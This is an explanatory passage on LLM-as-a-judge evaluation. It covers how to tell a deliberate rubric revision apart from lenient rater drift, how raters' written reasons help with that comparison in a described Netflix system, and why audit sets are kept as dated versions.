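In both cases, 15 more responses pass than before. In the first, readers still apply the old rubric the same way, so the revision explains the whole increase. In the second, readers have become more lenient even with the old rubric, and most of the increase is drift. Real results would need a margin for sampling error, and taking baseline scores from a second reading done at the time of the original scoring would guard against regression to the mean.

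Written reasons make the comparison easier to interpret. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes a system at Netflix in which human raters give a reason whenever they fail an explanation. If raters start citing a fault that the rubric doesn't mention, they have probably adopted a new criterion. If they cite the same faults but fail fewer responses for them, they are more likely to have become lenient. At Netflix, the raters' guidelines also provide the judge's starting rubric, so a deliberate revision can begin in one document and reach both the raters and the judge.

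Once developers approve a new standard, they need new reference scores. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends creating a new, dated version of the audit set for every change, even a corrected label, and never editing an existing version. Developers can still use the old version to check whether the judge has changed, and the new one to check whether it meets the current standard.
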